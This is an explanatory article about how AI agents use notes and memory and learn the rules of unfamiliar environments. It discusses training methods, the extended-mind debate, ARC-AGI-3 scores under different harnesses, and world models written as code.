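
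Memory helps most when the current view doesn't show what the agent needs to know. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a robot agent with and without the ability to decide when to use its memory, on 16 tasks with 50 matched episodes each. Without that ability, success fell by 17.2 percentage points on the ten tasks that require notes and by 3.0 on the others. *BrainMem* (2026) describes an agent without memory that was told to rinse a lettuce. It kept opening and closing the tap and never put the lettuce in the sink.

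### Moving what memory taught into the weights

Notes can also serve as a temporary aid during training. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets stuck because it takes its instructions too literally. When told to turn on a red light bulb, it keeps trying to focus on a bulb that isn't in the room instead of looking elsewhere. Reinforcement learning alone gives it only a low score for each failure, which doesn't help it search.

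A training method called EMPO² has the model write a tip after each attempt at a task, for example that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire. The method adds relevant tips to the prompt in some later attempts. For part of the training, it then removes the tips from the prompt, computes how probable the same actions would be without them, and raises that probability for actions from successful attempts. The model thus learns to take those actions without the tips.

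The tests used ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments (called SciWorld in the earlier simulation results). The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on five variants of each task and tested it on 20 others. Scores can range from −100 to 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen without further training | −61.3 |
| Reflexion (written notes, fixed weights) | 17.1 |
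| GRPO (reinforcement learning without notes) | 33.2 |
| EMPO², tested without notes | 75.9 |

On tasks that involve powering a component, EMPO² scored 94.3, compared with 15.1 for GRPO. In an online shop, EMPO² succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the best rival method 75.2, a difference well within the noise. EMPO² also rewards the agent for reaching new situations, which GRPO does not, so the gain can't all be credited to the notes. Performance on two tasks dropped when Liu and colleagues removed either kind of training that uses notes, which suggests that the notes matter. The test variants were new, but the kinds of task and the game's underlying science stayed the same. Liu and colleagues describe their results on entirely new kinds of task, where the agent could use fresh notes, as preliminary.

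*MemHarness* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on household tasks. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without memory scored 76.4 per cent, and one trained with a memory that it learned to adapt to its situation scored 85.2. The second agent still scored 83.0 when its memory was removed after training. Three quarters of the gain therefore came from changes to the weights, and the notes added about two points.

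### Learning to explore and remember

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter. Two methods from 2026 train exploration and memory together.

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, train an agent to produce three things at every step: a list of what it might try, an updated log of what it has learned, and an action. They first teach it to undo a step, for example by going back to the previous screen, so that trying something is not final. A second model then estimates how well suited each plan and log are to finishing the task. If $q_{\text{now}}$ is its value for the present log and $q_{\text{next}}$ its value after adding the screen that the agent has just discovered, the reward for exploring is

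$$R = \max\{\,q_{\text{now}},\ \gamma^2 q_{\text{next}}\,\}.$$

With their setting of $\gamma = 0.9$, a discovery raises the reward only if it makes the log at least 1.23 times as valuable. This discourages the agent from looking around once it knows enough.

Hua and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on Android apps and tested it on OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks that it had not seen. It succeeded 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent without this training and 64.3 per cent when trained on OSWorld itself, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit carried over. The transfer is impressive, although phones and desktops share menus, buttons and text fields. The result doesn't show how much the log contributed, because they didn't test the model with only the log removed.

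*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMEL, a method that measures novelty by *code coverage*, a record of which parts of a web application's code have run. An action counts as novel if it makes the application run code that hasn't yet run in that session. Pressing the same button again normally earns no reward, so the agent has to remember what it has tried. A frozen 2-billion-weight model computes one vector from the screen and action at each step. These vectors are the agent's memory, and a 7-billion-weight model reads them before choosing the next action. The memory grows with every step, so it is closer to a compressed long context than to Titans.

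JAMEL's training data came from a general language model that explored 86 applications with access to its full history. Tian and colleagues kept each episode up to its last novel action and trained JAMEL to imitate that model's choices. On ten unseen applications, they counted how many of 50 actions reached new code.

| Agent | Memory | Novel actions out of 50 | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
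| JAMEL | one vector per step | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text | full history | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with screenshots | full history | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| MAI-UI-8B | stored history, reformatted | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | recent steps and summaries | 5.9 | 5,864 |

JAMEL explored about as well as agents that reread everything, with a small fraction of the input. But Tian and colleagues report no run of JAMEL without its memory. They also didn't train the two small models they compared it with on the same exploration data, so part of JAMEL's lead over them may come from that data. The score measures how much new code the agent reached, which doesn't establish whether it could have predicted what a button would do.

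### A test for memory outside the agent

These comparisons have no agreed standard for when a record counts as an agent's memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) propose one for reinforcement-learning agents in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came before it. For example, if a reader always folds the corner of a page when she stops, she can infer from a folded corner that she has seen that page before, when it was still unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one observation can be removed from it without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

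For the test, they compare an environment $\xi$ with a copy $\xi'$ in which noise makes the artifacts unreliable. Let $P_{\xi}(C)$ be the performance of an agent with capacity $C$, roughly the number of its adjustable weights. The agent *externalises memory* if

$$P_{\xi'}(C') < P_{\xi}(C) \quad \text{for every } C' \le C,$$

where all the agents share one design. In words, without the record, no agent of the same size or smaller does as well.

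Their experiments test a related condition, whether a small agent with the record does at least as well as a larger one without it. This fits the definition as long as larger agents do better than smaller ones when there is no record. The agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path painted on the floor did better than one with 64 that could not. But the agent didn't make that path, so it is more like a signpost than a memory. A version in which the agent's own movements leave a fading trail is a better analogy to notes, and there the condition held clearly at only one size, 256 weights. The condition also held in three instances with landmarks on the grid, so the test seems to measure how much the surroundings help, whether or not they record the agent's past.

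Applying the definition to a language model requires more than the usual ablation. Qwen3.5-27B did better on AppWorld with its logs than without them, but this result compares only models of the same size. A full test would also include smaller models of the same design. It would be even more useful to know how much larger a model without notes must be to match one with them.

### A diary and a model

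Passing this test would show that notes can serve some of the functions of memory, but not that they model anything. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner keeps a diary with entries such as "drove forward from the door, hit the sofa". An entry yields a prediction only when something looks it up and assumes that the same will happen again. With enough entries, the diary and the lookup together would form a dynamics model of the living room. The diary would help in the flat next door only if its reader could infer a rule from the entries, such as "furniture stops the robot".

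*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A static store can usefully stand in for the world only as part of a system that answers an agent's queries with information relevant to its decision. This is still a lenient standard, because a diary with a good search tool would meet it. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), most existing systems retrieve stored text word for word, which gives agents an accurate record of the past without abstracting from it.

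A model can generalise when it writes notes, when it reads them back, or when training moves their contents into its weights. The ARC-AGI results suggest that current models are unreliable at generalising as they write notes when they have to do it repeatedly. A model's notes could also take the form of a program that simulates the environment and can be run to produce predictions.

### Otto's notebook

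Suppose a notebook does contain the rule, and the language model applies it correctly. Under the definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the network still hasn't *learned* a world model, because a simple function could read the rule straight from its input. But if we count the notebook as part of the system, the rule is internal, and the system learned it from experience.

Philosophers have argued about this boundary since Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind* in 1998. Their main example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he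 opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. If a process would count as remembering when it happens in the head, they see no reason why it shouldn't count when part of it happens on paper.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every book a person might consult as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he finds without checking. They are less sure about a fourth condition, that the information is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

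A language model with notes meets these conditions in some cases but not others. Constant use depends on the harness, which may load the notes every time or let the model decide. The model lacks easy access to a stored fact when the search misses it. Kwon's models trusted their notes too readily, while the model that marked random text as corrupted was more careful. The fourth condition holds for notes that the model wrote after seeing the evidence, but not for text that a user or an intruder inserted into the file.

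The best-known objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. They argue that Otto's notebook affects what he does, but so does the street map at the station, and this doesn't make either one part of his mind. They add that ink marks have meaning only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own.

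The point about causes applies fully to a language model. A file does not become part of the model by changing its answer, any more than a web page does. The point about ink is harder to apply because it is disputed whether anything in a language model has meaning of its own. Once the software has loaded a note, the network also processes it in the same way as its own chain of thought, so someone who counts the chain of thought as part of the model's reasoning needs another reason to exclude the note. One possible reason is that Otto without his notebook still has a lifetime of other memories and can go on learning, while a model with frozen weights keeps nothing from last week unless something outside the weights stores it. This makes the notes more important to the system but also easier to separate from the network, because another model can load the same file and continue from it.

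In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice and judge it by how reliably the whole system works, leaving aside the question of what a mind is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Donald Norman: a shopping list replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, a written rule replaces discovering how a world works with applying what someone has already found.

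Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who walks to the wrong place because his notebook has the wrong address, 51st Street. A similar test would be useful for language models. Two copies of a model would explore worlds with different rules, then exchange notes. If each copy follows the notes it received even after its predictions fail, the rules were in the notes and the network only applied them. If it responds to the failures by working out the right rules again, the network contributes something that the notes don't contain.

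## Agents that work out the rules of unfamiliar environments

An agent that enters an unknown world without notes must choose actions that reveal how that world works, keep track of their effects, and reason about which rules would explain them. Researchers usually do part of this work in advance. For example, the prompt for Mystery Blocksworld stated the rules, and the fine-tuned simulators of household tasks learned from tens of thousands of logs made by another agent.

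### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but no text explains what the actions do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test exploration, model formation, goal inference and planning. Players need only basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as that one object can block another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 environments.

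An invented game, much simpler than the real ones, shows what a player has to do. The screen is a row of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cell 0 is red, cell 2 is blue, cell 4 is grey and cell 6 is green. There are two buttons.

1. The player presses button 1, and the blue square moves from 2 to 3. Perhaps button 1 means "right".
2. She presses it again, and the blue square stays at 3. Perhaps grey is a wall.
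3. She presses button 2 three times, and the blue square moves left to 0. When it reaches the red cell, the grey cell disappears. Perhaps red is a switch that opens a door.
4. She presses button 1 six times. The blue square passes cell 4 and reaches the green cell, and a new level appears. Reaching green was apparently the goal.

She needed 11 presses. Someone who knew the rules would need eight, two to the left and six to the right. She needed the other three presses to find out about the wall.

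An agent could always see the whole state of this game, but not its rules. If it forgot its earlier presses, it would have to test the buttons again on every turn. Zhu points out more generally that a history of past transitions helps identify an unknown environment's dynamics even when an agent can see the current state.

She also can't tell from her 11 presses whether stepping on red opens the door for good or switches it between open and closed. She would find out on a level where the blue square has to cross the red cell twice.

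### Scoring the cost of learning

An early version of the test, which ARC Prize released in 2025, ranked agents by how many levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). With that many steps, an agent can make a lot of progress by trying every button and keeping a graph of which screen leads to which. This graph is a dynamics model in the form of a table, but it contains no general rule about doors and switches, so it is little help on the next level.

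The 2026 version makes this approach expensive. If a human baseline needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}.$$

If the baseline for the invented game is 11 presses, an agent that uses 22 presses gets 25 per cent, and one that uses 110 gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. Computation between actions doesn't count, so an agent can think for any length of time before it presses a button.

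An agent that finished every level but always used 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would therefore score 62.7 per cent, so that score doesn't mean an agent failed more than a third of the games.

ARC Prize's descriptions of the baseline differ. According to The Decoder, the baseline at launch was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, the change could multiply a score by up to 2.25. That would matter for close comparisons but is far too little to explain the rise in scores during 2026.

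### Scores from March to November

At the March release, the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder. The next two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. These scores and the later ones from ARC Prize are for unpublished games.

The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. They include scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made up of coloured-grid puzzles with worked examples.

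| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8 | 100.00 |

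Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are only two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but one scores 72 per cent on the games and the other less than 3 per cent. So a model can be good at finding a rule in examples chosen for it but bad at finding one by playing. The games also require it to choose informative actions, guess the goal and remember what it has learned.

ARC Prize runs the games with two harnesses, and the table doesn't show which one produced each score. The figure for GPT-6 matches the score of its main version, GPT-6 Astra, with the more favourable harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the other one.

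### The same model in two harnesses

The *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it "carries forward model-selected notes throughout the environment". The *Provider Adapter* harness uses each company's own features for managing its model's context. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces older material with a condensed version (compaction).

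The difference matters even in the invented game. After the second press, the model may have reasoned that grey is a wall, that red is the only thing it hasn't tried, and that it should go left next. If the harness discards this reasoning, the model starts its next turn with only the screen and its notes. If it noted only that grey blocks movement, it still has that rule but no longer has its plan to go left.

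OpenAI had complained about this kind of loss in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time let GPT-5.6 Sol see its past moves and some brief notes, but deleted its private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

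The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but this isn't fair to either company. Opus 5 got its score on the unpublished games, which seem to be harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on those games and 13.3 on the public ones.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

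| Reasoning effort | Standard, score (%) | Standard, cost | Adapter, score (%) | Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 49.8 | 96.7 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 38.2 | 98.0 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 48.1 | 98.4 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 40.7 | 99.9 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 37.3 | 98.4 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 26.1 | 98.6 | 17.3 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning helped a lot once the model reasoned at all, but in the Adapter harness it made almost no difference. A natural explanation is that reasoning partly makes up for forgetting, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can work some of them out again from the record of moves. The token counts support this, since the Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. But the Adapter scores were so close to 100 that extra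 reasoning had little room to improve them, so the experiment can't establish that reasoning stops mattering once memory is good.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the top row, where Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7. Compaction may account for much of the gain, or the setting may leave more reasoning in place than its name suggests.

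We can't tell from this comparison which possibility is right, because the two harnesses differ in several ways. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports a score for preserved reasoning alone or for compaction alone. OpenAI also trains its models with both features, so a model could do worse in the Standard harness because it has less information, because the setup is unfamiliar, or both. The preserved reasoning is hidden, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what it contains. A cleaner experiment would change one feature at a time, use a model trained to work with every version, and give each run the same number of tokens.

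François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, but harnesses built for the test are not. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". His rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means the highest scores measure a model together with its company's memory system.

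Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a better-controlled comparison, in which two harnesses ran the same model through the same interface on the public games, without access to the rules. They scored 20.54 and 8.25 per cent. Both harnesses update the agent's skills as it plays, so the comparison shows that how an agent manages what it has learned affects its score, but not how it would score with no memory. These are also Karten's own figures for his own system.

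An agent's understanding of a game can also come from its harness. The Decoder reports that, at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one known game with a hand-designed harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

### What the agents wrote down

The model's notes are visible in the Standard harness. When Astra played the game s5i5, in which the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of coloured parts, it invented a shorthand. It wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" to record where to click to shorten the part with colour 9, rotate something, or lengthen the part with colour 14. Another note lists the parts' current lengths, and another gives the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

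ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. They contain the parts of a world model, since the list of lengths describes a state and the list of controls describes what each action changes. However, ARC Prize chose these examples for their precision, and it had seen similar notes from other models. Finding out how general such a rule is requires testing it on the next level.

Astra's efficiency is better evidence that it had learned something general. At maximum effort in the Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, which an agent can't do by trying everything. ARC Prize found that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped the mechanics. This pattern was more abrupt than it had expected before the release, when it thought even successful models would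 need much more exploration than people.

But a model might need few actions either because it learns quickly or because its training already favours the right rules. Most people who play the invented game will guess that a coloured cell in a dead end is a switch, because they have played other games. If a company trains its model on thousands of similar puzzles, the model will start with many such guesses.

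The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes evidence of this for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize credited its jump to 30 per cent to stronger logical reasoning, and noted that it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. But Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from that game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

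The result still has value, because a stock of likely rules is an inductive bias, and no agent could learn a game in a few dozen moves without one. An agent that knows a hundred mechanics can handle many new games that combine them, but it may fail when a game uses a mechanic it doesn't know. ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly limited format, and says Astra's results don't show that Astra is a general intelligence.

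Telling an agent to explore more doesn't solve the problem. Hua and colleagues tested this on agents that operate Android phones, combining three model sizes with four training methods. When they told the agents to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations, scores fell in eight of the 12 combinations. All three models trained with LAMER dropped by between three and five points, even though that method was designed to teach exploration. The agents often tried actions that revealed little, or failed to use what they found.

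To help show how people choose their experiments, the dataset in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records people thinking aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3. Researchers can then compare both their moves and their reasoning during play with the models'.

### Free exploration followed by a test

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both how well an agent learns the rules and how well it uses them to win. An agent that understands a game perfectly but plans badly gets a low score, and an agent can win without learning anything about what lies off its route. In the invented game, for example, the player never finds out what button 2 does at the red cell.

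Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, propose a procedure called WorldTest that separates the two. The agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no score or goal. It then takes a test in a related environment, without knowing in advance what the test will involve. The procedure doesn't depend on what form the agent's knowledge takes, so it applies equally to people, language models and programs.

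AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three kinds of test in each, which makes 129 tasks. For the invented game, the tests might look like this:

- **Prediction.** The agent sees a recording of play with part of the screen covered, and has to choose what was underneath. If the blue square has just passed cell 4, the covered red cell must have been stepped on earlier.
- **Change detection.** The world behaves normally at first, and then one of its rules changes. The agent has to report when this happens, for instance when the blue square reaches red and the door stays shut.
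- **Planning.** The agent has to bring about a particular arrangement, such as the blue square at 5 with the door open.

Change detection is the most revealing of the three, because an agent can notice a broken rule only if it expected the rule to hold. The agent also can't rely on a memorised winning route.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3), and the people did better. Giving the models more computation raised their scores in some environments but not in others, as one would expect if they sometimes lacked an observation rather than computation. The models also reset the world or waited for a turn less often than people did, though both are good ways to isolate a cause. For example, if something moves while the player waits, the player's last action didn't cause it.

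All three models are much older than those that now finish nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still valuable, because a model can score 100 per cent on games it is trying to win without showing that it would detect a rule change.

### World models written as code

An agent can also write its theory of an environment as a computer program and let the computer check it. In the invented game, this works as follows:

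1. *Observe.* The agent presses button 1 and records that the blue square went from 2 to 3.
2. *Propose.* A language model writes a program that adds one to the position for button 1 and subtracts one for button 2.
3. *Check.* The computer runs the program on every recorded step. For the second press it predicts that the blue square will be at 4, but the record has 3.
4. *Repair.* The language model sees the failed prediction and adds a rule that the grey cell blocks movement.
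5. *Plan.* A search algorithm tries out sequences of presses inside the program, looking for one that reaches the green cell.

At this point the search fails, because in the repaired program nothing ever removes the wall. *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), one of the first systems of this kind, has a neat way to continue. It requires the program $T$ to satisfy two conditions. The program must reproduce every recorded step, so that

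$$T(s, a) = s'$$

whenever action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. It must also be optimistic, which means that some sequence of actions has to reach a reward according to the program. With the wall in place, the language model can meet the second condition only by inventing a way past it, such as a rule that the red cell opens the door. The plan that follows from this guess takes the blue square to the red cell and tests the guess. If the door stayed shut, the record would contain another step that the program got wrong, and the language model would have to think of something else.

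After the 11 presses, the program might look like this:

```python
def step(blue, shut, button):
    new = blue + 1 if button == 1 else blue - 1
    if new == 4 and shut:
        new = blue
    if new == 0:
        shut = False
    return new, shut
```

Tang, Key and Ellis tested their system on grid worlds, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and on household tasks in text. It needed far fewer interactions than reinforcement learning with neural networks. It also called the language model less often than agents that consult one at every step, because planning inside a program takes little compute. It could apply its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code. However, the programs described only deterministic worlds, and the system received a list of objects instead of an image, so it didn't have to work out what the objects were, which is much of the difficulty in a real environment.

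Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the idea to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro received a game's written rules and some recorded play, and wrote functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and recognise the end of the game. For card games, it also wrote a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. A standard search algorithm then chose moves by using the program to simulate many possible continuations. The study tested the agent on ten games, four of them invented for the study. In nine of the ten, it did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Gin rummy, which has several phases and complicated scoring, was the hardest to model, and the programs for it did not become fully accurate.

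The prompt gave the DeepMind agents the rules, so they didn't have to discover them. Their success shows that a language model can translate rules into code, and that searching with correct code can produce better play than the model's own judgement. A model playing these games without instructions would have had to work out the rules itself, a harder problem that WorldCoder tackled in simpler worlds.

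In 2026 code became a common tool for ARC-AGI-3, where nobody supplies the rules. Tufa Labs' open-source agent, which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize that year, uses a small language model that turns the screen into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one with rules for combat, one that predicted where the patrols would go, and one that compared those predictions with what appeared on the screen. Astra thus set up much of WorldCoder's cycle of checking and repair on its own.

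### What the program shows about the network

Anyone who reads the program above can find a mistake in it. If the blue square is at 0 and the player presses button 2, the program puts the square at −1, off the edge of the screen. The agent never tried this, so no recorded step contradicts the program. To find a similar gap in a network's activations, researchers would have to suspect it first and then build a probe for it. The program is also easy to experiment on. If someone deletes the two lines about the red cell, the planner will no longer find a way to the goal, which shows that the plan depends on those lines.

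A program can pass the check without containing any rules. A list of the 11 recorded steps would pass, just as the stored tic-tac-toe boards predicted every next board. A person can tell whether a program contains rules by reading its code, and a computer can do so by testing the program on a level that wasn't used to write it.

The program is much weaker evidence about the network that wrote it, partly because the check discards failures. If a language model writes a correct program only one time in 20, a system that keeps trying until a program passes will succeed within 50 independent attempts about 92 per cent of the time. The final program then looks like the product of insight, although most of the model's theories were wrong, so the number of attempts is worth reporting with the result.

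The network may also have seen a similar program in training. This is likely for Sokoban but less likely for a newly invented game, so DeepMind's four new games are more informative than chess would have been. A network can also write a rule that it can't apply reliably. Language models that made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi after a few dozen moves could write a correct program for the whole puzzle.

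Otto's notebook raised the question of whether a tool like this program is part of the agent. Researchers could test more directly what the network itself has learned. After the agent finishes a game with its code, they could remove the code, leave the record of moves in the context, and ask the model what each button will do in a position it hasn't seen. If its predictions were as good as the program's, the network would also have learned the rules in a form it could use. If they were much worse, the network would have been good at writing and repairing theories of the rules but would have relied on running the code to make predictions. With this distinction in mind, ARC Prize interprets Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.
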